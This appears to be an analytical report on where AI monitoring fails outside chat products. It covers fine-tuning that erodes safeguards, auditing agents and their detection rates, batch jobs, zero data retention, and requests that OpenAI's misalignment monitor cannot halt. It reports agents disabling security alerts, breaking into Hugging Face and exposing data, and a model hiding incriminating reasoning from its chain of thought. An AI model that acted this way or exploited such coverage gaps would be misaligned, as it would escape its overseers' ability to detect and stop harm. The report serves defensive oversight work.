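# Unmonitored deployment surfaces: fine-tuning APIs, new tool integrations and internal use

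## How a chat product is monitored, and what that monitoring assumes

Companies that develop large AI models use automated systems to scan what users ask and what the models answer, and staff investigate the more serious cases. Developers first built these checks for chat products, where a person types a message and reads a reply. The same models now also answer requests from other companies' software, operate computers and do research inside the companies that made them. A check designed for chat may not run in these settings, or may run but miss important problems.

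A deployment surface is any route by which someone uses a model or makes it act, such as a chat app, an API endpoint (an interface through which other software calls the model), a fine-tuning service, a tool connection or an internal research job. A monitor is an automated system, often a model, that reads a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and flags or stops harmful ones. Coverage is the share of a surface's activity that a monitor reviews.

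A tool is a function that lets a model act or fetch data outside the conversation, for example by running code, searching the web or sending email. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a customer's or team's own examples, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

### One message through the checks

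A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the checks around that model in enough detail to trace a single message through them. Suppose a ChatGPT user asks for help with a respiratory virus experiment that keeps failing. OpenAI treats such troubleshooting as dual-use, meaning that it serves ordinary science but could also help somebody build a weapon.

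Some safeguards depend on the account and apply before any system reads the message. OpenAI can set a stricter refusal boundary for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and it applies different rules to users it believes are under 18. Vetted life-science organizations can apply for a more permissive setting. Account rules can also block a person entirely, but they rely on identity and past behavior, so they can't detect the first bad request from an otherwise unremarkable account.

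The question next goes to a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. OpenAI's is fast and crude, and decides only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. The virus question does, so the system escalates it to a slower monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. Using two tiers reduces the computation needed. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut the computing overhead of its own classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on what the light check flags.

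A check on the input can stop a request before the model produces anything. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a monitor examines all the text and images going into the company's image generator, and a violation prevents generation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder response, which is to add instructions to the model's system prompt (the standing text that precedes a conversation) when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware.

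If the message gets through, the model may decline to answer. Developers train it to do this, so the system that writes the answer also judges whether to write it, unlike a separate monitor. The model has access to the whole conversation, which helps when no single message reveals the user's purpose. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses, against 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI drew the test prompts from synthetic data, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) and real use, so the score does not estimate how often Astra fails in everyday traffic. OpenAI trains these refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

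In higher-risk cases, OpenAI runs another set of classifiers on the model's activations, the internal numerical patterns that produce its text, while the model writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the response, and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. The pause can hold back only text that the system has not yet sent. The safety reasoner places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk class. An ordinary user asking about a failing virus experiment could well be blocked even if the model would have helped, because OpenAI applies tighter limits here than it trains into the model.

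The provider may then store the exchange. Storing it doesn't block misuse, but reviewers can later use the log to find patterns that no single message contains. At OpenAI, accounts that pass defined risk thresholds may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. The possible outcomes range from extra monitoring to a ban. Anthropic uses a method called hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries for account-level misuse. This is meant to catch activity such as automated influence operations, in which each post might look harmless on its own. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. This analysis can take longer because no user is waiting for a reply.

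### Blocking and after-the-fact monitors

These checks differ most in when they act. A blocking monitor, such as the input check on the image generator, must approve an action before it takes effect. An after-the-fact monitor, such as account review, examines activity that has already happened, so it can only raise an alert or limit further harm. Account review may end a campaign of misuse, but it cannot withdraw an answer that somebody has already read.

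Blocking delays every request and stops some legitimate ones. After-the-fact review avoids the delay and can draw on a longer history, but it lets the first harmful act through. A chat product can use both without much difficulty, because a few seconds' delay in a text reply is tolerable and most of the harm comes later, from what a reader does with the text.

### Misuse and misalignment

The safeguards along the virus question's path all guard against misuse, the harmful use of a model by a person. Developers now also monitor for misalignment, behavior by a model that departs from what its developer or user intended. OpenAI designed Astra's cyber safeguards to address both a malicious actor who uses the model to attack hardened systems and a model that itself takes an unauthorized action that causes harm, possibly with no malicious user involved. The company kept this division for its next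 release, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes that card on safeguards against "unauthorized actions by models during otherwise legitimate work".

Monitoring for misuse and monitoring for misalignment need different evidence. A misuse monitor can catch a lot from the request and the answer, but a request that leads to misalignment may be innocent. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes an internal agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. The instruction contained nothing that a classifier for malicious requests should flag.

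OpenAI's misalignment monitor therefore reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. It checks for signs that the agent is going outside the user's instructions, for instance by transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes nobody requested. The monitor runs while the agent works and does not hold each step for approval. It can pause or end the conversation when it detects a potentially severe problem, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur first. By the definitions above, it is an after-the-fact monitor, though a quick one. Its evidence has also become somewhat weaker, since OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

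### Five assumptions

Chat monitoring depends on conditions that are easy to overlook because they usually hold when a person types messages and reads the replies.

One assumption is that the model in use is the model the developer tested. OpenAI measured Astra's refusals on Astra, and it trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. If the weights change afterwards, the old test results describe a slightly different model, and the classifiers may no longer match its activation patterns. The remaining protection has to be measured again.

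The design also assumes that a person reads the answer before anything happens. When an agent calls a tool, the file changes or the email goes out without anyone reading it first. Anthropic faced a version of this problem before it released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Its evaluations indicated that the tool could increase the production and distribution of spam, and the company built new detection methods before launch, with an option to disable the tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. Srikumar and Nguyen report that most of the tools agents use now take actions, such as editing files, running code or executing transactions.

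Monitoring also assumes that harm is visible in the text, which is doubtful even in chat. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful workflow. The problem is worse with agents, because a monitor that receives only a command to delete a folder has little basis for telling whether the folder holds temporary files or a company's only backup.

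Later review depends on the provider keeping records. Some customers have a contract term called zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing them. A monitor can still examine this traffic as it passes, but no transcript remains for later review. Customers who try to keep complete records of their own agents face other obstacles. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank that uses agents to sign up clients, logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive, and the data is held by several companies that do not share it.

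Finally, the design assumes that all traffic passes through one gateway, where the provider can place its classifiers. This works for a provider that serves everyone through its own app, but in practice customers reach the models by several routes with different terms. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a verification program through which security professionals can apply for adjusted limits, and the conditions depend on whether the customer uses Anthropic's own products or Amazon's cloud services. OpenAI also says that its enforcement thresholds and practices vary by product surface. When another company's app stands between the person and the model, OpenAI relies on that company to attach an identifier for each end user so that OpenAI can act against one person without penalizing the whole app.

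The table gives the assumptions that fail most plainly on each of the other surfaces.

| Surface | What fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The model in use is the model the developer tested | The customer's examples change the weights after testing |
| Batch jobs and raw API calls | A person reads the answer first; the provider keeps the records | Software may consume the output directly, and some contracts rule out storage |
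| Tools | A person reads the answer first; the harm is visible in the text | The effect takes place outside the conversation |
| Staff agents | A person reads the answer first; all traffic passes one gateway | Agents act on company systems, and their traffic may bypass the checks on customers |
| Training and evaluation runs | The model in use is the model the developer tested; all traffic passes one gateway | The model is still changing or awaiting its tests, and it runs on research infrastructure |

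When an assumption behind chat monitoring fails on another surface, a good chat monitor is no evidence about that surface, and someone has to show separately that a check works there. The surface may still be monitored. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls on training and evaluation after the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and it now applies misalignment monitoring to all tool-using work with Astra inside the company.

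### Three kinds of gap

"Unmonitored" can describe three rather different situations, and the repairs differ as well. (A monitor may also have everything it needs and simply judge wrongly. That is a problem of accuracy, and chat has it too.)

In the simplest case, no monitor runs. OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitor to Astra in the Chat Completions API because, it says, the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. This exclusion is deliberate, and fairly reasonable if the restriction holds. A route that nobody remembered to connect to a monitor would look the same in the coverage figures but be much more worrying. Developers could fix a forgotten route by connecting a monitor or closing the route.

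Elsewhere a monitor runs but lacks the information it needs. Some requests to OpenAI's newer Responses API arrive without a persistent conversation identifier. The misalignment monitor still examines each one and can send the customer an alert, but it cannot join the requests into a complete sequence of actions or automatically pause the conversation. It could cover 100% of requests and still miss any harm that appears only across several steps. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not help, because they would also be unable to link one request to the next.

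The remaining gap is that a monitor may flag something and nobody responds in time. Inside OpenAI, the monitoring system pages staff who can stop a job. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, so the speed of the response depends partly on the customer. Srikumar and Nguyen doubt that these teams can handle the extra alerts, because security analysts already face thousands a day, many of them false, and 71% of security operations center workers report burnout. They also mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. They do not say whether a monitor raised an alarm during those two hours, so the delay could have come from slow detection or from an alert that nobody read. Meta would need to know which before deciding whether to buy a better monitor or put more people on call.

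## Fine-tuning access: when the customer changes the model

Fine-tuning removes the first condition that chat monitoring relies on, because it gives the customer a model that the provider has never tested. Most customers fine-tune for ordinary reasons, such as sorting documents, keeping answers to a fixed format or getting a small, cheap model to do one job well.

### From upload to use

A company that wants a model to sort customers' letters into its own categories first prepares a file of examples, each pairing a letter with the correct category. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* calls for at least ten examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones. The company then uploads the file and creates a job that specifies the base model, the training file and the training method. The base model can be one of OpenAI's own or one that the company has already fine-tuned.

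Supervised fine-tuning, which suits this task, trains the model to reproduce the answers in the file. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers and trains the model to favor the better one. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no sample answers. In the version that AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes, the customer supplies a grader, either code or another model, that scores the model's attempts, and training favors whatever scores well. Such a job is harder for a provider to judge in advance because what the model learns depends on the grader as well as the file.

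During training, the provider's computers go through the examples, usually several times, and adjust the weights as they go. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a complete and usable copy of the model, after each pass and keeps the last three. It then runs a safety evaluation on the fine-tuned model. If the model passes, the customer can replace the original model's name in API calls with the new model's identifier.

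### Why the original model's tests do not carry over

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of its behavior. A customer who fine-tunes a model on examples of sorting letters can therefore change what it refuses without intending to.

In 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM tested how fine-tuning affects the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. According to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the work, fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in both models. This cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's public API. Fine-tuning on 10 to 100 examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful, and that moderation tools did not flag, was also enough to override safeguards. Training on popular, entirely harmless datasets weakened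 them too, though by less.

The result for harmless datasets applies to far more customers, because few want to weaken a safeguard. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning mostly removes a restraint and adds little new harmful behavior. Their models complied with kinds of requests that never appeared in the training examples. If the explanation is right, scanning a file for dangerous information can't determine whether the job is safe, since the base model may already have that information.

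These were 2023 models, but Microsoft (2026) reported in February that small amounts of training data can still shift a model's safety behavior, despite years of work on safety training. However, Brauchler, quoted in TechInformed, says the technique affects models people download and run themselves and does not directly affect online chatbots whose weights users don't control. A fine-tuning API falls between the two, because the customer never holds the weights but does choose the data that changes them. Microsoft's result is therefore a good reason to test every adapted model, but it is weak evidence about how often a harmful fine-tuning job would get past a provider's checks.

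Fine-tuning can also produce misalignment. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) discusses earlier research in which mildly harmful examples from one field made a model misbehave much more widely. A customer who assembles a dataset carelessly could cause this by accident. Tests that cover only the customer's own subject might well miss the misbehavior, since it can appear in fields the training data didn't cover.

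### What the providers check

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has published the clearest account of a checking pipeline. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, and describes one check before training and another after.

Microsoft first scans the customer's training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer receives a message naming the categories and asking them to fix the data. Before the customer can deploy the trained model, Microsoft simulates a conversation with it and measures how often its answers are harmful in the same four categories. If the rate is above the acceptable level, the customer can't deploy the model and again receives a message naming the categories. Microsoft doesn't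 charge for a job that fails either check. When a customer pauses a job, Microsoft also makes the checkpoint deployable only after a safety evaluation.

Customers can't alter the thresholds, even if they have customized the filters that run when the model is in use. Microsoft doesn't store training data as part of the evaluations, and it logs only whether the model was deployable. This protects confidential data, but someone who later investigates a suspect model can't use the log to see the answers behind that result.

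The simulated conversation is a fairly crude test. In the safety evaluations that Microsoft offers for customers' own applications, one GPT-4o model carries out adversarial attacks and another labels the replies. The fine-tuning check uses Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics and probably works in much the same way. Microsoft's *Transparency Note for Azure AI Studio safety evaluations* warns that such evaluations are not comprehensive, work best on English text and do not replace manual red-teaming. A customer who trains a model to work in another language may therefore get a weaker check without knowing it.

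OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold. Besides the subjects on Microsoft's list, these cover advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, instructions for illicit acts, propaganda and sensitive data. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories the model failed. It also screens the training file. A customer's post on its developer forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, reproduces an error message from when the moderation system rejected a file, either because too many examples violated OpenAI's policies or because the file was an attempt to create outputs that would.

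Both companies mainly test for harms that content moderators have long dealt with. Neither list has an entry for misalignment, or a separate one for biological weapons or cyberattacks, the subjects on which OpenAI is strictest with Astra. OpenAI's category for illicit acts may cover some of those two subjects. OpenAI also lets customers train a model to call tools, and testing such a model through conversation would show little about how it uses them. These omissions matter less for an old, weak base model than for a strong one.

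### Which models customers can change

If fine-tuning mostly releases abilities that the base model already had, the choice of base model roughly limits the harm it can do. The models that OpenAI's customers can now fine-tune are fairly old. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for new work but lists only the GPT-4.1 family and GPT-4o for fine-tuning.

OpenAI was already offering the GPT-4.1 models in April 2026, but it has since restricted who may fine-tune them. On May 7, it closed fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and on July 2 it cut off those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will no longer be able to create fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o shut down on January 14, along with all their fine-tuned versions, so a model trained at the last moment will be usable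 for little more than a week.

OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning API reduces exposure, but it would be a mistake to count it as a safety measure. OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer guesses that the company is short of computing power. Another points out that reinforcement fine-tuning was available only for o4-mini, an older reasoning model, and OpenAI no longer lists that method.

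Microsoft offers a stronger base model, GPT-5, and made reinforcement fine-tuning of it generally available in May 2026, but with gated access. One variant, which Microsoft calls agentic, trains the model to use the customer's tools while it reasons. Microsoft kept training of the older GPT-4o open to customers who had started by March 31, 2026.

Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, no longer appears to offer any way to fine-tune Anthropic's Claude models, unless a customer has a private arrangement. Claude 3 Haiku went on general release for fine-tuning there in November 2024, when Bedrock was the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). It is still the only Claude model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, which offers it in a single region. But AWS's *Model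 lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that the model reached its end of life in that region on September 10, 2026. AWS also bars new fine-tuning jobs on any model with "Legacy" status, which since September 30 has included the last of the Llama models on the fine-tuning list.

Google, by contrast, has expanded fine-tuning access. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked for access to fine-tune a Gemini 3.1 model because the menu offered only the 2.5 generation. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning of the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20, 2026. Google Cloud also added a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini models to its console in the autumn.

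Amazon's SageMaker service works with open-weight models, which anyone can download. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B among them. A provider's check prevents less misuse here, because someone with bad intentions and enough hardware could train the same model themselves without any check.

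| Provider | Models open to fine-tuning | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano; GPT-4o for images | Active existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft (May 2026) | GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, GPT-5; several Phi, Mistral and Llama models | GPT-5 gated |
| AWS, Bedrock | Amazon's own Nova and Titan models; gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B by reinforcement | No new jobs on Legacy models |
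| AWS, SageMaker | Open-weight models, including gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek distillations | The original weights are public |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash; Gemini models by reinforcement | Reinforcement in preview |

### An auditor that sees the data and both models

Scanning the training file and testing the finished model each cover only part of a fine-tuning job. Egler and her co-authors tried combining the two by giving an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asking it to score the job's risk from 0 to 10 before release. They worked through the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programs, at Thinking Machines Lab and at Anthropic.

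The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read individual examples or request a summary of the entire dataset. It could also ask both models the same question and compare the answers, run code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts. Unlike a collection of existing checks, it could form a suspicion from the data and then adapt the questions or the benchmark to test it. A typical audit lasted around 20 turns.

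The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight harmful models and five benign ones. Each training example for the harmful models looked harmless to content moderation, and several of these models appeared relatively safe on a standard test. The researchers also made the benign set difficult on purpose, including a model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and one trained on insecure code for educational use. They audited each model 20 times with every combination of tools, so each combination had 160 chances to catch a harmful model and 100 chances to raise a false alarm.

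With the full set of tools and an alarm at a score of 9 or more, the agent flagged 56.2% of the audits of harmful models, or 90 out of 160. It flagged 1% of the audits of benign models, which means one. Egler and colleagues also report how it did with fewer tools and at other false-alarm rates:

| What the agent could use | Caught at 0% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
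| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples, dataset summary, questions and adapted benchmark | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of those, plus code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Asking the models questions without seeing the data was almost useless, because the agent didn't know what to ask. Any release test that looks only at the finished model could have the same problem. Reading the examples was the most useful single tool in the table, but the agent did much better when it could act on what it had read.

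The 56.2% detection rate may not be reliable. With the same tools, detection falls to 6.2% if the provider tolerates no false alarms. If the agent cannot run code, detection falls to 4.2% at the 1% false-alarm rate but hardly changes at the 5% rate. Running code did help the agent with some of the harmful models, but changes this large more likely mean that the result at 1% depends on the scores of a handful of benign audits. The researchers also calculated the false-alarm and detection rates from the same set of audits, so a new set of jobs could easily give different rates.

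Some of the false alarms were at least partly right. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were incoherent and not very helpful. The researchers counted it as benign because the training had no harmful purpose, but a provider might still want to know about those failures. The researchers also acknowledge that a sufficiently skilled auditor can jailbreak an ordinary model and then wrongly blame the fine-tuning.

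Repeating the audit seems to help. In another experiment, the researchers audited each job ten times and gave the results to another agent, which could investigate further before scoring the job. When the agents could only read the training examples and question the models, this method caught 49.4% of the harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. It is probably the more promising design, but it requires at least ten times as many audits, and the researchers already consider the cost of a single auditor an obstacle to deployment.

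### Ten malicious jobs among ten thousand

Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is low enough depends on how rare malicious jobs are, and no provider in this field has published that figure. Suppose 10 jobs in 10,000 are malicious and the agent performs as it did in the study.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs | about 6 | about 4 | 10 |
| Legitimate jobs | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

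The provider gets about 106 alarms, of which roughly one in 19 is real, and it still releases four malicious models. Moving to the 5% setting would raise the average number of malicious jobs caught only from 5.6 to 6.0, but it would raise the number of false alarms from 100 to about 500. The setting with no false alarms would catch an average of 0.6 malicious jobs, so it would catch one or none in most batches of this size.

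The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that 10 jobs are malicious. If 100 were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so more than a third of its alarms would be real. A provider that offers fine-tuning only to vetted customers will have fewer malicious jobs to miss, but a larger share of its alarms will be false.

The figure of 100 false alarms is also very uncertain, because it is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models. Even if those audits had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or between 3 and 540 false alarms in this example, and they weren't independent because they covered only five models. The rate on everyday jobs could be lower, because the researchers chose difficult benign cases, or higher, because five datasets can't represent what thousands of companies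 upload.

OpenAI has said that thousands of organizations trained hundreds of thousands of models through its API. At a 1% false positive rate, every hundred thousand legitimate jobs would produce a thousand false alarms. Human reviewers might be able to handle that many cases. Rejecting them automatically would be much harder to defend, because nearly all the rejected customers would have done nothing wrong.

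### Legitimate customers and unexplained rejections

Customers already complain about much simpler checks. The customer who posted about the blocked file had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very sensitive setting, which flagged none of them. The same file had worked on GPT-3.5. The error message did not identify the examples at fault or which of its two possible reasons applied. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed an evaluation that the old one had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, so the check was probably at fault, not the customer's data.

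OpenAI has a better case for blocking the file than the customer supposed. The 2023 experiments and the auditing study both found that a dataset can do damage even when moderation clears every example in it. A clean result from the public moderation model doesn't show that the file is safe, so a provider that relied on such results would miss the jobs it has most reason to worry about. OpenAI also has a reason not to explain exactly what triggered a rejection, since the explanation would help a malicious customer as much as an honest one.

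That argument is strongest for details about individual examples, and it hardly justifies withholding the category or the stage at which a job failed. OpenAI already names the failed categories when it evaluates a finished model. Microsoft gives some customers a sample of the offending line numbers, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable for ordinary content checks. Forum posts can't be used to estimate how common wrongful rejections are, but they show that the explanation a customer gets depends a good deal on which check the job failed.

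Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked for help with a classifier that had to learn from violent text. Microsoft's scan of the training data had counted 70 violations, but removing those examples would have left the classifier without the examples it needed. Her organization already had permission to change the content filters for models in use, but this did not extend to the scan. A fixed threshold makes sense for an unknown customer because it leaves nothing to negotiate. For a customer Microsoft has already vetted, whose model is meant to recognize violence rather than describe it, a person could review the job and grant an exception at little risk.

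### What monitoring in use adds

Every check described so far happens before the customer starts using the model, and the tester has to guess which questions might bring out harmful behavior. Monitoring the model in use avoids this guesswork, because someone who has slipped a harmful model past the release tests still has to send it requests and receive its answers through the provider's systems. Microsoft's serverless service doesn't let customers download a fine-tuned model, so they have to run it on Microsoft's computers. If they could download it, the release test would be the last check.

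Monitoring models in use would also allow a better response to those 106 alarms. The provider could release the suspect models under closer watch, with a filter blocking harmful output, while staff investigated. Legitimate customers could then start work instead of receiving an unexplained rejection. Filtering would be easy for a classifier like Ayala's, because the model should only ever produce labels. The arrangement is much less attractive if the monitor only reviews outputs after the fact.

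It is unknown how many of the four missed jobs such a monitor would catch. Egler and her co-authors leave monitoring of models in use to future work, and a figure for ordinary chat traffic would be a poor substitute because the fine-tuned model may refuse less often, leaving more for the monitor to stop. OpenAI also could not practically retune its activation classifiers for hundreds of thousands of customers' versions. A monitor that reads text can serve all of them, but it has to recognize the harm from the text alone. Customers with permission to relax their content filters lose some of that protection.

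Monitoring during use is also the only one of these checks that covers models already in service. OpenAI's customers can keep running their existing fine-tuned models until the base models are shut down. If OpenAI introduced a stricter release test today, it would not affect a model that passed an easier one last year unless OpenAI tested that model again.

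## Batch jobs, raw API calls and zero data retention

Providers can monitor a model most easily when they can see and keep whole exchanges, but they may be able to do neither when customers use the model through an API. Even if the weights are exactly the ones the developer tested, the customer's software controls what goes into each request, and the contract may require the provider to delete the text as soon as the model has answered.

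### What an API request leaves out

In ChatGPT, OpenAI writes the standing instructions, stores the conversation and knows which messages belong together. A business that calls the API writes its own instructions and, in the simplest arrangement, stores the conversation too. The model retains nothing between calls, so the customer's software resends the earlier messages with each new one. The software often shortens or summarizes them first, usually to save money, and the provider then receives the history only in that form.

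The customer also decides how to divide the work into requests. A law firm's program might split a contract into 200 clauses and send each one separately to be classified. Every request makes sense by itself, but none shows what the firm is doing with the contract. A harmful project split this way can look just as ordinary, particularly if the requests come from several accounts.

### How a batch job works

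A batch job packs many API calls into one file. According to OpenAI's *Batch API*, the customer writes one request per line, labels each, uploads the file and creates the job. OpenAI validates the file, runs the requests and writes the answers to an output file. The answers may come back in a different order, so the customer matches them to the requests by label. Requests that fail go into a separate error file. Customers use batches for work that can wait, such as running evaluations or sorting a large dataset. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a similar service, which also accepts requests that use tools or continue a conversation.

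| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Turnaround | Within 24 hours, often sooner | Usually under an hour, with a 24-hour limit |
| Price | Half the price of live calls | Half the price of live calls |
| Largest batch | 50,000 requests or 200 MB | 100,000 requests or 256 MB |
| Results available for | 30 days, or as little as one hour if the customer chooses | 29 days |
| Zero data retention | Does not apply | Does not apply |

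OpenAI doesn't describe the validation step as a safety check, and it may test only whether the file is in the right format.

### Is a batch harder to oversee?

The main reason to think so is volume. An OpenAI customer can create 2,000 batches an hour, or 100 million requests at the maximum batch size, although a separate limit on queued text almost certainly stops nearly everyone long before that. Nobody reads the answers as they arrive, so nobody stops the job when the first strange answer appears.

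But a batch also gives the provider time for checks that would be too slow for chat, because the customer has agreed to wait up to 24 hours. Before releasing the results, the provider could run a slower and better monitor on every answer and compare the requests in a file with one another. This would be a blocking monitor, but it wouldn't have to make customers wait longer than they agreed to. Neither company's batch documentation describes such a check.

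A provider that monitors batch jobs would have to withhold individual answers, because withholding whole files would soon become unworkable. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 100,000, about 39% of full 50,000-request batches would contain at least one false alarm. At one in 1,000, the average full batch would contain 50 false alarms, and almost no full batch would have none. A provider that withheld only the flagged answers could deliver the other 49,950 on time and list the rest in the error file. The computing cost might be a bigger obstacle, since a monitor that needs a lot of computing would reduce what the provider earns from work it sells at half price.

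A batch also leaves more of a record than some live calls do. The provider has to store the file to process it later, so even customers with zero data retention give up that protection when they use batches. OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* says the company retains these customers' input files, outputs and errors. However, OpenAI distinguishes the data a feature needs to work from its abuse monitoring logs, and its data documentation does not make clear whether safety staff may open a zero-retention customer's batch files.

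Neither company's batch documentation describes batch traffic escaping a check that applies to live calls. This is only weak evidence that none does, because a company is unlikely to disclose such a gap in a user manual. High volume alone doesn't show that batch jobs are harder to oversee. A provider could probably use the waiting time to check them for misuse more thoroughly than live calls. If it didn't, it would have much the same difficulties as with live calls, but on a larger scale.

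### Which API requests OpenAI can halt

OpenAI's misalignment monitor covers some types of API request more fully than others. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* has a table showing what happens to requests for the models it covers.

OpenAI can monitor and halt a Responses API request that uses persisted reasoning, a WebSocket connection or OpenAI's compaction. Persisted reasoning carries the model's earlier reasoning into the next call, a WebSocket connection stays open between calls, and compaction condenses a long conversation so that it can continue. With any of these, OpenAI can recognize a later request as part of the same conversation and block it. Responses requests that use none of them can only trigger alerts. This monitor doesn't cover Chat Completions requests, though OpenAI's other safety checks still do.

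OpenAI's descriptions differ slightly. Its help article *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* lists as monitored only Responses requests that use one of the three mechanisms. A customer whose software uses none of them may not receive alerts.

The help article also limits the system to Astra models. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, OpenAI said more generally in a post on October 29, 2026 that the monitor covers tool-using work with models above the critical cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In the API, this means Responses requests that use tools. A customer who runs an agent on a less capable model therefore doesn't get this monitor, even if the agent can delete the same files. OpenAI also doesn't routinely pass external cases to its human reviewers, although it does so for its own staff's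 agents.

A conversation without an identity is hard to halt because the monitor runs behind the agent. Suppose an agent is clearing out old customer records and, at step 12, deletes a table it should have kept. The monitor reads step 12 when the agent is already at step 13. To stop the agent, OpenAI has to recognize the request for step 14 when it arrives and refuse it. This is simple on an open connection. Otherwise, step 14 is a new request from the customer's account, perhaps one of thousands that minute.

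OpenAI could try to match requests by their text, but the customer's software may have shortened the history since the last step. Many conversations in the same application also begin with identical instructions, so similar text doesn't prove that two requests belong together. Blocking the customer's access key would stop the agent, but it would also cut off everyone else who uses the application. Alerting the customer is a reasonable fallback, because the customer can look up which of its processes sent the request. A blocking monitor would avoid the problem by withholding the answer at step 12, but it would delay every step of every agent.

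To receive the alert, a customer must first set up a webhook, an address to which OpenAI's systems send automatic messages. The message contains only an identifier, which the customer's software uses to fetch the details. If a customer hasn't set up a webhook and OpenAI can't link its requests together, the customer gets neither a halt nor an alert, though OpenAI can still correctly count the traffic as monitored.

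After a successful halt, OpenAI returns an error and tells customers not to retry the task automatically, to preserve the records and to have a person check what the agent has already changed. Customers may also get an alert that OpenAI paused the request, but this means only that OpenAI registered a block, so they still have to check whether the agent stopped.

OpenAI's table has no row for batch jobs. A batch can contain Responses requests, and OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra among the models available for batch, so it is unclear whether this monitor reads requests sent in batches. The omission probably matters less than it seems. An agent that uses tools on the customer's computers has to wait for each batch to finish before the software can run the tool and submit the next step, so few people would run a long task that way.

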